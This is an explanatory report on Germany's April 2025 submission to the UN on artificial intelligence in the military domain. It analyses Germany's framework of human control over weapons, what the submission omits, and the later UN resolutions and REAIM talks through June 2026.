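# Germany's 2025 submission to the UN on artificial intelligence in the military domain

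## Why the UN asked for states' views, and what Germany had already promised (2021 to April 2025)

Germany's submission to the United Nations (UN) on artificial intelligence (AI) in the military domain is a government policy statement of about three pages, dated 11 April 2025. In it, Germany describes how its armed forces, the Bundeswehr, use AI or may come to use it, which international commitments it has accepted, and what kind of human control it considers necessary for weapons. The Secretary-General published the text in an annex to his report of 5 June 2025, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (A/80/78), together with the replies of 30 other states and the European Union.

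Military AI covers more than weapons. In *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs gives examples that include decision-support software for commanders, counter-piracy and border security. States that replied to the Secretary-General added logistics, predictive maintenance, procurement and training.

### The resolution and the vote

According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, governments discussed military AI mainly as a question about autonomous weapons until 2023, when they began to address the broader subject. They first did so outside the UN, at conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) that the Netherlands hosted in The Hague in February 2023 and South Korea hosted in Seoul in September 2024. The two hosts also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which adopted their resolution in 2024. The Dutch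 government, in *United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution* (2024), described the resolution as an outcome of the call to action that governments had issued in The Hague. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *ROK-led Resolution on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain Adopted* (2024), said that the two countries had worked on it since early 2024 and that it was the first UN resolution proposed on military AI.

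One motive for taking the issue to the UN was to reach more states, since the UN has 193 members and 61 countries had endorsed the Seoul document. The Dutch disarmament ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, gave other reasons in an October 2024 speech (Government of the Netherlands, *UNGA 1C*). He said that armed forces were already using AI in conflicts, in some cases "with devastating humanitarian effects", and that the gap between states that have the technology and states that lack it could widen.

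The outcome was *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (UN General Assembly, 2024), known as resolution 79/239. It began in October 2024 as draft A/C.1/79/L.43 in the First Committee, where all member states deal with disarmament. The printed draft lists 22 sponsors, including Germany, and the General Assembly's catalogue names 43 more that joined later. Germany describes itself as part of the "core group" of co-sponsors. The draft already contained the final wording of the paragraph requesting states' views, so Germany had sponsored the request about six months before it responded.

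The committee approved the draft on 6 November by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. North Korea and Russia voted against, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained, according to the United Nations report *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. After its budget committee had examined the cost, the full General Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The Assembly's summary of the vote gives only totals, but the two opponents were very probably North Korea and Russia again.

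Despite the lopsided result, there was some disagreement about the wording. A transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2024), records separate votes on 13 paragraphs. The preamble's passage on safeguards, which include "measures that relate to human judgment and control over the use of force", passed by 143 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Most of the difference from the final 159 comes from delegations that took no part in the paragraph vote, so the figures are poor evidence of wide resistance to human control. Still, two states opposed even this mild wording, which lists control as one kind of safeguard and has states apply it in line with their existing obligations.

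### The law that applies

In resolution 79/239, the General Assembly affirmed that existing international law applies to military AI at all stages of its life cycle, from design to decommissioning. No state voted against that paragraph, and 12 abstained. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations and create no new legal duties for states.

For weapons, the most important part of this body of law is international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Its rule of distinction allows attacks on combatants and military objectives and forbids attacks on civilians. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Under the rule of precautions, those who plan and carry out an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. All three rules require judgment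 about the particular situation. Some states told the Secretary-General that AI could improve compliance by giving commanders a better picture of where civilians are and reducing human error. Several also feared indiscriminate force and doubted whether anyone could be held responsible for an unlawful attack.

A state is supposed to look into such problems before it fields a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds Germany, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out its own weapons reviews and does not have to publish them. Software is harder to review because an update or new training data can change how a system behaves after the review is finished.

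### Why the request set autonomous weapons aside

In paragraph 7 of the resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of member and observer states on the opportunities and challenges that military AI brings for international peace and security, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". It also asked him to write a substantive report for its next session, with a summary of those views, a catalogue of existing and emerging proposals for norms, and an annex containing the replies. In paragraph 8, it also invited views from international organisations, the International Committee of the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry.

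Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are, roughly, weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, though states dispute the exact definition. States have discussed them for years in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts or bans particular arms such as blinding lasers. The discussions take place in a Group of Governmental Experts, which the treaty's parties instructed in 2023 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group could therefore prepare a treaty or something weaker. It decides by consensus, so a single government can hold it up. Its chair, in den Bosch, reported in October 2024 that the group had made progress towards a working description of the weapons and had some text on possible prohibitions and regulations.

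Under the two-tier approach, states would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used in accordance with international humanitarian law and regulate the rest, for instance by limiting the area or time in which a weapon may operate. Germany coordinates positions among several of the states that favour this approach.

The Assembly most likely set the limit in paragraph 7 because of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. In the preamble it praised the expert group's work and noted the need for "complementarity" between those discussions and the broader ones on military AI. The Secretary-General had also just produced a separate report on autonomous weapons, A/79/88, and A/80/78 refers readers to it for states' positions. On 2 December 2024, three weeks before the vote on military AI, the Assembly had passed a separate resolution on those weapons, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), by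 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions. A second round of questions on the same weapons would have duplicated this work and might have given opponents in Geneva a reason to stall.

Winning votes may also have been a reason for the limit. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists the states that abstained on autonomous weapons. Seven of them (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Türkiye and Ukraine) sponsored the military AI draft. Most of these countries are close to Russia or at war with it, and they were evidently more willing to support a text about responsible use than one aimed at a class of weapon. No sponsor gave this as the reason for the limit, but the overlap suggests that the narrower request was easier to support.

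The request for a "specific focus" guided states' replies but did not forbid any topic. Several states still raised autonomous weapons, and Germany also devoted a central passage of its submission to weapons.

### Fifty-eight days to reply

On 12 February 2025, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs asked all member and observer states for their views in a note verbale, the formal unsigned letter that diplomats use for routine business. In a parallel note to international organisations, the office set a deadline of 11 April and warned that it would post later replies only on its website (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 2025). States thus had 58 days to reply. A letter to civil society, scientists and companies followed a day later with the same deadline. To help states prepare their replies, *AI in the Military Domain*, a briefing note from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, set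 out background, points to consider and suggested reading (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025).

Germany's reply is dated the day of the deadline. Eight weeks is a short time for ministries to agree on new policy, which may help explain why so much of the text refers to things Germany had already agreed to elsewhere.

### Germany's earlier commitments

The oldest of these are the principles of responsible use that NATO adopted in 2021 as part of its AI strategy. Germany says that it helped to draft them and "remains fully aligned" with them. There are six, and in Germany's summary they come to the following:

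- **Lawfulness.** States develop and use AI applications in accordance with the law.
- **Responsibility and accountability.** People remain responsible for the design and operation of AI in military systems, so that somebody can be called to account.
- **Explainability and traceability.** It must be possible to understand an application and to follow how it arrived at a result.
- **Reliability.** Systems have to be safe, secure and robust throughout their life cycle.
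- **Governability.** There must be appropriate interaction between human and machine.
- **Bias mitigation.** Developers and users work against unwanted bias, which Germany's summary treats together with governability.

These standards are for an alliance and its members, and their wording is open to interpretation. "Appropriate" interaction could mean that an operator approves every strike, or only that an operator can switch a system off. Germany told the UN that the Bundeswehr follows all six principles for AI in weapon systems, for as long as the systems exist.

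REAIM produced the next two texts, the Call to Action of The Hague in 2023 and the Blueprint for Action of Seoul in 2024. Germany endorsed both, as did Greece, whose own reply describes them as joint statements on actions for the responsible development and use of military AI. The Dutch government lists the questions behind the process as who is responsible when AI makes a mistake, whether anyone can trust it with decisions about life and death, and how to prevent an arms race. Roughly 2,000 people attended the Seoul meeting, which Kenya, Singapore, Britain and the Netherlands co-organised. By early 2025 the organisers had held regional consultations on several continents and planned a third conference in Spain, which was later postponed to February 2026.

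The United States initiated the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Germany signed it and also co-chaired, with Austria, the working group on oversight, which is part of a follow-up process where participating states discuss how to put the declaration into practice. Germany also belongs to the AI Partnership for Defence, a group of like-minded countries that exchange experience on AI ethics and coordinate what they say about AI policy.

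Germany made its latest commitment two months before it wrote to the UN. At the AI Action Summit in France in February 2025, states adopted the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI-enabled Weapon Systems. Germany endorsed it and told the UN that this was a way of "highlighting the importance of safeguarding human control".

These texts are not treaties, so a government that ignores the NATO principles or abandons the Political Declaration breaks international law only if its conduct also violates a binding rule, such as the ban on attacking civilians. Germany calls the Political Declaration and the REAIM process "political commitments". The pressure to follow these texts comes from partners' expectations, from follow-up meetings where a state has to show what it has done, and from any national rules a government bases on them.

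Germany's account of its promises on human control is uneven. Its summary of the NATO principles mentions human responsibility and human-machine interaction, but neither amounts to control, since a commander can bear responsibility for a weapon that nobody can stop. Germany says it endorsed the REAIM documents and the Political Declaration, but doesn't describe what endorsing states are expected to do. It names human control as the purpose of the commitment only for the Paris Declaration. That declaration deals with AI-enabled weapons, which include the autonomous weapons that the Assembly had steered its request away from.

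## What Germany told the UN in April 2025

Germany (2025) opened its submission with two aims. States must be able to take the opportunities new AI offers, without anything hampering technological progress, and they must develop and use military AI responsibly and "in full compliance with international law". Germany called this a "balancing act" and said international exchange was essential to mastering it.

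Later in the text, Germany repeated the first aim more firmly. It said progress "must not be hampered", particularly because the technologies are dual-use, meaning the same software can serve civilian and military purposes. A restriction aimed at armies could therefore also affect hospitals or carmakers. Germany added that it needs AI for defence and deterrence.

Compliance with international law is a duty that Germany cannot trade for military advantage, while progress is a policy goal. The two aims conflict mainly in doubtful cases, such as target-recognition software that does well in tests but produces results nobody can explain. Germany gave no rule for deciding such cases.

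UN editors lightly edited the text for A/80/78 without affecting its meaning. They changed "any weapons system" to "all weapons systems" in the passage on human control and tidied the grammar elsewhere.

### How the armed forces use AI

Most of the uses Germany listed were still plans. The Bundeswehr was "examining the possibility" of using AI to gain superiority in information, decision-making and effectiveness, to improve administration and logistics, and to predict when complex equipment would need maintenance. AI was already helping specialists detect crises early by analysing large amounts of data. Germany also called AI an integral part of major defence projects, some of them European, but named none.

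Such a list can hide unresolved questions, as with the Future Combat Air System planned by Germany, France and Spain. *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle* (Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs 2021), a paper for the German research institute SWP, noted that the three countries had not yet agreed what limits to set on the system's autonomous functions. The submission does not show whether they have agreed since.

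"Decision-making superiority" roughly means deciding faster or better than an opponent. Faster decisions leave people less time to check a machine's output. Other states raised this danger with the Secretary-General, but Germany did not. The only specific risks Germany named for conventional forces were the difficulty of making allied systems work together and unintended bias, including gender bias.

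Germany said that the Bundeswehr sets "the highest legal standards" for AI in weapons. The Bundeswehr follows international humanitarian law, the NATO principles and the guidelines of the government's Data Ethics Commission, an expert body on data and algorithms. Germany did not describe the office or procedure that applies these standards.

### Six sentences on human control

Germany's most detailed statement of policy is a six-sentence paragraph about AI-based weapons. In the first sentence, Germany called "an effective framework of human control" a necessary condition for ensuring that any weapons system complies with international humanitarian law. The word "any" means that the condition also applies to weapons without AI. Human control alone does not ensure compliance, since soldiers can fully control a weapon and still use it unlawfully.

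Germany did not explicitly say that the law itself requires human control, and states disagree on whether it does. According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), Austria and Pakistan consider human control and judgment implicit requirements of international humanitarian law, while the United States considers them useful guidance. Germany's wording comes close to the Austrian view, because a state that must comply with the law and cannot ensure compliance without human control can hardly do without it.

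In the second sentence, Germany adds that control implies "not only technical control but also an element of judgment". Technical control is the ability to steer, limit or stop a weapon. Judgment involves assessing the situation, for instance whether destroying a bridge justifies the expected harm to nearby civilians. An operator who can switch a weapon off but knows nothing about the target area has technical control but little basis for judgment. Germany did not specify who must exercise judgment, or when.

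The word "judgment" may also have helped Germany with its ally, the United States. Dahlmann and colleagues explained that the United States preferred to speak of "appropriate human judgment" and rejected "human control", which it understood as direct manual intervention. Germany used both terms.

The third sentence defines the framework as "technologically possible steps and actions" that set clear boundaries for the system's algorithm. The definition does not mention people. "Technologically possible" is also ambiguous. It could require a state to use every safeguard that engineers can build, or excuse it from any safeguard that they cannot build.

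In the fourth sentence, Germany called international law "a central element within these boundaries". Programmers can write some legal limits into software fairly easily, such as a ban on firing outside a given area or at listed hospitals. Proportionality is harder to program because the value of a target and the danger to civilians can change within minutes. Dahlmann and colleagues argued in 2021 that machines lacked the understanding of context needed to weigh the two. AI has improved greatly since then, but the law still requires the people who plan and decide on an attack to make this judgment.

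In the last two sentences, Germany called context "of utmost importance" on the battlefield and said it believes the framework can take context into account. Dahlmann and colleagues argued that a weapon shooting down missiles over the open sea probably needs less supervision than one stopping combatants from crossing a land border, where civilians may also be present. A long mission over a large area calls for closer supervision than a short one in a small area.

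### Approval of each attack, or limits set in advance

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to destroy tanks in an area of ten square kilometres over the next half hour. There are two ways to apply Germany's paragraph to this mission.

On one reading, a person has to approve each attack. The drone finds a tank and sends an image, and an operator decides whether to strike. The phrase "an element of judgment" supports this reading, since it is difficult to judge an attack without knowing the specific target.

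On the other reading, limits set in advance are enough. The commander checks that the area contains enemy tanks and no civilians, restricts the drone to that area, that half hour and that type of target, and lets it strike without further approval. The commander still exercises judgment, but earlier, when setting these limits. The definition in the third sentence supports this reading, because it allows the algorithm to "operate" within its boundaries.

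The difference matters if a bus full of refugees stops beside a tank after twenty minutes. An operator who has to approve the attack may notice the bus, but a commander who relied on the earlier check will not, and the attack will go ahead unless the drone can detect the change and hold its fire. Germany did not choose between the two readings, and both fit all six sentences.

Germany's earlier statements favour limits set in advance, with some reservations. Dahlmann and colleagues reported that the German delegation in Geneva did not consider constant physical control strictly necessary. In its view, the operator had to know the system, the target's surroundings and how the two would interact, and had to be able to trust that the weapon would act as intended. In August 2025, four months after the submission, Germany and ten other European states presented a paper in Geneva on the "human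 element". Bruun and colleagues cite it as an example of the view that the human involvement needed depends on the context of use.

### The fuller account of 2024

Germany had explained the framework at greater length in its views on autonomous weapons of 23 May 2024, which the UN General Assembly circulated in A/79/88. There it listed six elements:

- methods of data analysis and measures against unintended bias
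- training, so that operators can predict and explain what a system does and answer for its use
- rules of engagement, and weapons testing in accordance with Article 36
- a human chain of command that keeps the system within limits on time, area, type of target and scale
- technical safeguards, such as self-destruction or self-deactivation
- procedures for reporting possible violations of international humanitarian law

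None of these requires a person to approve each target. Yet in the same document Germany wrote that "the decision over life and death must be made by humans" and that people must be "continuously able to exercise control". The second demand goes further than setting limits in advance. If an enemy jams the radio link to a drone, its operator can no longer intervene, even though the drone stays within its limits. Such a drone could meet the April 2025 wording but not the May 2024 wording. Germany did not repeat either demand in the submission.

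Germany's 2024 definition of LAWS was also narrow. It covered only weapons that identify, select, track and attack targets outside human control and a responsible chain of command, allow no further human intervention, and can set their own objectives or change their mission. A weapon that picks its own targets but cannot change its orders would seem to fall outside this definition. Germany considered LAWS in this sense incompatible with international law, but few armed forces would want a weapon that can discard its orders, so a ban would require them to give up little.

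Germany made a separate exception for some defensive systems. It said the Patriot air defence system must be able to fire without human intervention after activation, because incoming missiles leave too little time. It called such systems "automatic" rather than autonomous, since their algorithms are deterministic and do not work with probabilities. This distinction is weak because a trained neural network can also give the same output every time it receives the same input, yet nobody can easily predict how it will respond to an unfamiliar one. Dahlmann and colleagues made a better case for MANTIS, a similar German system. They counted it as an autonomous weapon but concluded that in many contexts it remains under sufficient human control, even when nobody intervenes, because of how and where soldiers use it.

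A few months before the submission, Germany's *Working Paper* (2024) for the Geneva talks extended the framework to the whole life of a weapon, so that states should develop, deploy or use weapons only within it. Germany also wrote in it that states broadly agreed on the substance, "whatever language countries choose". That may be true of the general principle, but the two readings above differ in substance as well as language.

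### Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

Germany's comments on weapons of mass destruction kept to the subjects the UN had asked about. Germany warned that AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons "might have serious repercussions for strategic stability or nuclear escalation". Command and control covers the warning systems, communications and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response. A false alarm from a machine could be disastrous if leaders have only minutes to check it. Germany asked for "specific attention" to the subject, said the debate was in its early stages, and mentioned a conference on AI and weapons of mass destruction it had hosted in Berlin in June 2024.

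Germany did not ask that only humans decide on nuclear use, although it had already supported similar wording in the Seoul Blueprint. The Blueprint, which appears in full in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), calls it "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, named this commitment as one of three points in the Blueprint that could matter most for future norms. Some nuclear-armed states had already made the same promise, so repeating it would have carried little diplomatic risk.

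Germany noted that two treaties already ban biological and chemical weapons entirely. It then made three claims about how AI could help someone break the ban, some more convincing than others.

The first is that large language models can spread knowledge that people could misuse to make such weapons. This concern is sound and has grown since April 2025. Newer models are much better at biology, and leading developers have added safeguards against such misuse. How far a novice could get is less certain, because making and spreading a dangerous agent also takes materials and laboratory skill.

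The second claim is that AI and synthetic biology together could produce new proteins that "escape detection" because of changes to the DNA sequence. Germany's example, AlphaFold, is a program that predicts the shape of a protein, and related programs design new ones. Companies that sell custom DNA check orders against known dangerous sequences. A protein with a different sequence but the same harmful function could pass this check. Computer tests published in 2025 confirmed the weakness but also showed that better screening software could catch most of the redesigned toxins. Even if a sequence passes the check, somebody must still produce the protein, and it must work.

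The third claim, that AI could help to develop biological weapons against specific ethnic groups, is the most speculative. Germany said this "could" happen and offered no evidence. Most human genetic variation lies within populations rather than between them, and neighbouring groups overlap heavily. A weapon would have to exploit a genetic feature that is common in one group, rare in all others, and makes people vulnerable. AI can search genomes faster, but it would find such a feature only if one existed.

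Germany promised to work with partners on ways to assess these dangers and to "introduce possible regulations". It also wants to use AI for verification (checking whether states keep their treaty promises), risk reduction and bioforensics (tracing where a biological agent came from). AI could be especially useful for the ban on biological weapons, which has no inspection system, but Germany gave no example. France was more concrete in its reply, mentioning the detection of changes at weapons production sites.

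### What Germany wanted from diplomacy

Germany called the existing forums "an excellent framework" and promised to help carry out the political commitments on military AI that it had already joined and win more support for them. It neither proposed nor rejected a new UN process on military AI. It wanted the discussions to include all regions, as well as industry, civil society and academia, and it pointed to its funding for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. It also wanted common standards in NATO and the European Union so that the Bundeswehr's AI could work with that of its partners.

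The submission's only deadline was for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, where Germany wanted the expert group to fulfil its mandate "in time, preferably by the end of 2025". According to Bruun and colleagues, the mandate ran until 2026 and did not require a final report before then, so Germany was asking the group to finish early. This was optimistic, because the group had only ten days of meetings in 2025 and worked by consensus. Germany also did not specify what the group should produce.

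### What Germany left out

The submission omits five subjects that a reader might expect it to cover. Germany had addressed each of them elsewhere, either in its own words or by endorsing a joint text.

| Missing subject | Nearest wording in the submission | Earlier German position |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights law | "international law, including international humanitarian law" | Endorsed the REAIM Blueprint, which includes human rights law "as applicable" |
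| Weapons reviews | "the highest legal standards" for AI in weapons | Listed testing under Article 36 in its 2024 views |
| AI that recommends targets | "decision-making" superiority | Endorsed the Blueprint, which singles out decision support for combat |
| Only humans decide on nuclear use | "Specific attention is necessary" | Endorsed the Blueprint's passage on nuclear weapons |
| A new treaty | Support for "political commitments" | Called in 2024 for a new protocol to the CCW |

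The submission's short length only partly explains what it leaves out. Germany brought up the NATO principles, the Political Declaration and the REAIM process in three sections each, so it had room for a sentence on weapons reviews.

The missing call for a treaty is the easiest omission to excuse, because the Assembly had asked mainly about subjects other than autonomous weapons. Germany's position on a ban had changed over the years. Human Rights Watch (2019) recalled that the German foreign minister had urged states in 2018 "to ban fully autonomous weapons", but by 2019 Germany and France were proposing a non-binding declaration. In its 2024 views, Germany supported a legally binding prohibition of LAWS in a new CCW protocol, together with regulations for other weapons with autonomous functions. Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous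 weapons* (2024), a summary from the Stop Killer Robots campaign, counted Germany among the supporters of a binding instrument. The omission in April 2025 is weak evidence that Germany's position had changed again, but someone who read only the submission would not learn that Germany wanted a treaty.

The submission does not mention human rights law, which is more surprising. Armed forces also use AI outside armed conflict, for example to analyse large amounts of data for signs of a crisis. Human rights law, including the right to privacy, is the main protection for people whose data the forces collect. Resolution 79/239, which Germany sponsored, explicitly refers to human rights law.

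Germany's submission left out weapons reviews, so other states could not learn from it how Germany checks software that changes after approval. Germany was already legally required to conduct these reviews, and the omission did not change that. In the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Germany and the other endorsing states had agreed to take steps "such as legal reviews" and to publish appropriate information about how they implement the declaration. The submission would have been a convenient place to publish that information.

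The most serious omission is AI that recommends targets, which the UN's request clearly covered. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) names targeting, planning and intelligence analysis as uses that the wider debate now covers, and points to reports from Gaza and Ukraine. Targeting software sifts data from drones, satellites or telephones and suggests whom or what to attack. A person formally decides whether to accept the suggestion, but may see only what the software has selected and may approve out of habit or for lack of time. The Political Declaration calls for training against this tendency, known as automation bias. Germany wrote its framework of human control for "weapons systems" and did not say whether a program that proposes targets but fires nothing counts as part of one.

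## The UN report of June 2025 and the talks on military AI that followed

Germany's submission takes up about three of the 151 pages in the Secretary-General's report. Few diplomats will have read the whole report, so a submission's influence depended partly on what UN staff included in the summary at the front.

### A summary without names

The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025) begins with a roughly nine-page summary of states' replies. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, then gives his own conclusions in twelve paragraphs. The rest consists of annexes containing the replies from governments, the European Union, the Red Cross, an African human rights body, campaign groups, researchers and Microsoft.

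The summary hardly ever links a view to a country. It uses "several States", "many States" or "the view was expressed", without explaining how many governments each phrase stands for. A view held by only one government can therefore look as weighty as one shared by ten, and readers have to search the annexes to find out which country asked for what.

The drafters also had fairly few replies to work with. Thirty-one states sent their views, compared with 73 on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues took the difference as a sign that governments have more developed positions on autonomous weapons, though the eight-week deadline may also have deterred some. The United States is not among the 31.

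The closest match to Germany's text is in paragraph 36, which lists principles for the technology. One entry, "Governability, by ensuring appropriate human-machine interaction and bias mitigation", is identical to the wording in Germany's reply except for a comma. It merges the same two NATO principles that Germany had merged, so the UN drafters very probably took it from Germany, though they gave no source.

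Other passages match Germany's submission less closely. Paragraph 24 mentions possible "repercussions for strategic stability and escalation" from AI in nuclear command, which is close to Germany's warning. In paragraph 47, states oppose restrictions that would hold up innovation and technological progress. Germany had argued this, but so had Argentina, China and France in different words.

The summary does not use Germany's own term, the "framework of human control". It gives "context-appropriate human control and judgment" and "meaningful human control" as examples of concepts that states had mentioned. It also omits Germany's speculative claim about weapons against ethnic groups and keeps only the general concern that AI could help people make biological weapons. The phrase in the summary that most clearly comes from the submission is one that Germany had adapted from NATO.

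### What human control requires

Paragraph 34 of the summary records that many states stressed human control and responsibility "at all times". Others objected that the concepts were not sufficiently defined, and at least one warned that "meaningful human control" could hamper legitimate research or unduly restrict military AI.

France was more specific than Germany about who has to do what. Its reply said that an operator or military leader must be able to use their own judgment to check whether a system's results comply with the orders given and with the law. Because this rule refers to a system's "results", it would also cover a program that only proposes targets, a case that Germany left open. But France did not say whether the check has to come before each attack. It also wanted formal chains of responsibility among the people who command, control and carry out an operation. It called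 the definition of appropriate human control "a complex issue" and wanted to solve it without restricting what the technology can do.

Although Austria considers control a legal requirement, it wrote relatively little about it. It commented only briefly on autonomous weapons and restated its support for a binding treaty on them. But it called for guardrails on decision support systems and referred to "the necessity of human agency" in their use. Both of these neighbours addressed a subject that Germany had left out.

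Russia makes the most instructive comparison, because so much of its reply resembles the German position. It accepted that people should have control over AI-based weapons and listed ways of exercising it:

- limits on the types of target and on the time, area and scale of use
- tests under realistic conditions
- trained operators
- the ability to intervene quickly and switch a weapon off

Nearly all of these are also among the six elements that Germany had given the UN in 2024.

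The German submission and the Russian reply also differ on human control. Russia would allow either a human operator or "an upper-level control system" to intervene, and the latter could presumably be another machine. It wanted each state to choose its own forms of control, and it dismissed terms such as "meaningful human control" as having no legal bearing. Germany, by contrast, called human control a necessary condition for complying with international humanitarian law and said that it includes an element of judgment. But Russia could probably have agreed to Germany's sentence about setting boundaries for the algorithm.

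### Whether the UN needs a new process

States also disagreed about the purpose of further talks and the forum for them. According to paragraph 46, some preferred a legally binding framework and others saw no need for new law at present. Several rejected even the idea of norms for "responsible" use, arguing that it lacked consensus. According to paragraph 54, several states suggested a dedicated process, such as an open-ended working group, which all UN members can join. The opposing view was that creating a new UN process would be inappropriate for now.

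France wanted a dedicated process and suggested that the First Committee could host it. It hoped that a single framework would replace scattered efforts, while the Geneva group on autonomous weapons would continue after 2026. It also wanted decisions made by consensus. That would give Russia a veto, but France considered the active participation of states that develop and use these systems "absolutely essential".

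Russia opposed any additional forum. It called the Geneva group the best place to discuss military AI and also accepted the UN Disarmament Commission as a venue. It criticized the REAIM conferences as "non-inclusive" and divisive. Austria praised the forums it already belonged to and, like Germany, did not ask for a new one on military AI.

Germany and Russia thus both preferred existing forums, but they meant different ones. Russia wanted talks in a forum where it has a seat and can block decisions. Germany also supported the Geneva group, but most of the processes it praised take place outside the UN, among states that chose to join. Willing states can agree on more when their opponents don't take part, but those opponents then make no promises. In this case they include Russia, which is fighting a major war with growing use of AI.

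Guterres noted that governments had so far discussed military AI largely outside the UN. In paragraph 66 he recommended that the Assembly take concrete steps during its 2025–26 session towards "a dedicated and inclusive process". Germany had not ruled out a new process, but it considered the existing ones "excellent" and so had little reason to press for another.

Guterres also differed from Germany on substance. He agreed that AI could make military operations more accurate, but wrote that important questions about how international law applies remain unresolved, a point Germany had not discussed. Germany had treated dual use as a reason not to hamper progress, but Guterres called how easily armies can repurpose civilian AI a "growing cause for concern" because it makes oversight and accountability harder. He also urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, will make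 any decision on using nuclear weapons. Germany had not called for such an agreement.

### Resolution 80/58

In resolution 80/58 of 1 December 2025, the Assembly decided to hold informal exchanges on Guterres's report in Geneva in 2026, a smaller step than he had recommended. The Netherlands and South Korea again sponsored the text, and Bruun and colleagues list Germany among the main co-sponsors.

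The resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States had supported the 2024 resolution. This time its delegation objected that the text "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

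That objection seems exaggerated for a three-day meeting with no power to negotiate. The exchanges may become a step towards the process Guterres wanted, as Bruun and colleagues suggest. The modest format was convenient for Germany, which could support a discussion open to all UN members without deciding whether it wanted a permanent UN process.

### Germany's abstention on AI in nuclear command

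On the same day, the Assembly adopted a new resolution on AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. It demanded that humans keep control and oversight of these systems for as long as nuclear weapons exist.

Germany abstained when the First Committee voted on Mexico's draft on 31 October 2025, according to the UN voting record. It also abstained on the two paragraphs that the committee voted on separately. Austria was one of the draft's sponsors, while France and Russia voted against it. The committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly's vote was 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions, and Germany did not vote against the draft there.

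In the committee, NATO's three nuclear powers (Britain, France and the United States) voted against the draft as a whole, and the other 29 members abstained. The most likely explanation for Germany's abstention is solidarity with its allies, since NATO relies on nuclear deterrence and the resolution presents human control as a safeguard until states abolish nuclear weapons. However, NATO members did not vote the same way on every paragraph, as Belgium and Canada supported one of the two on which Germany abstained.

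Germany could abstain and still oppose letting a machine launch a nuclear weapon. Even the three NATO powers that voted no had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of actions critical to nuclear decisions. The resolution covers entire command, control and communications systems, so a government could make that promise and still object to the resolution. But Germany had now passed up two chances in seven months to tell the UN that people must stay in control of nuclear weapons, although it had endorsed similar wording in Seoul. Its omission of the point from its submission therefore looks more like caution than an oversight.

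### REAIM and the Political Declaration lose ground

The REAIM process and the Political Declaration, for which Germany had promised to win support, have both run into difficulty since April 2025.

An independent commission that grew out of the 2023 REAIM conference published its guidance for governments in September 2025, and South Korea launched it at a UN Security Council debate. The postponed third REAIM conference met in A Coruña in February 2026. Monika Ermert (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the German technology site heise, that only 35 of the 80 states represented had signed the final recommendations. The figure in Seoul had been 61. Germany signed in A Coruña, but the United States did not.

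The recommendations were that governments should examine the risks of military AI in more detail and document decisions so that others can trace who is accountable for the use of automated weapons. Germany had accepted much the same in NATO's principles on accountability and traceability. The recommendations were modest, so their content was probably not the main reason so few governments would sign the text. More plausible causes are the American change of course and a general reluctance to make promises while rivals make none.

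The Political Declaration is in a more awkward position because the United States, which initiated it, voted against the Assembly's resolution on military AI in 2025 and stayed away from the exchanges in 2026. Neither act withdrew the United States from the declaration, and the other endorsing states can continue without American participation, since each applies the measures to its own forces. Germany and Austria can also keep collecting good practices on oversight. But winning new supporters will be harder when the country that wrote the text opposes even an informal UN discussion of the subject.

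Later events weaken the case for Germany's choice of forums. In April 2025 Germany could reasonably argue that voluntary groups moved faster than the UN. A year later REAIM had fewer signatures than before, while 167 states had voted for talks at the UN. This comparison somewhat overstates the UN's progress, because voting for talks commits a government to much less than accepting rules for its armed forces.

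### The Geneva exchanges of June 2026

The informal exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026 and were open to states, international organisations, researchers, campaigners and companies. The first session was to establish "a shared baseline" and include an overview of A/80/78, according to the agenda, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

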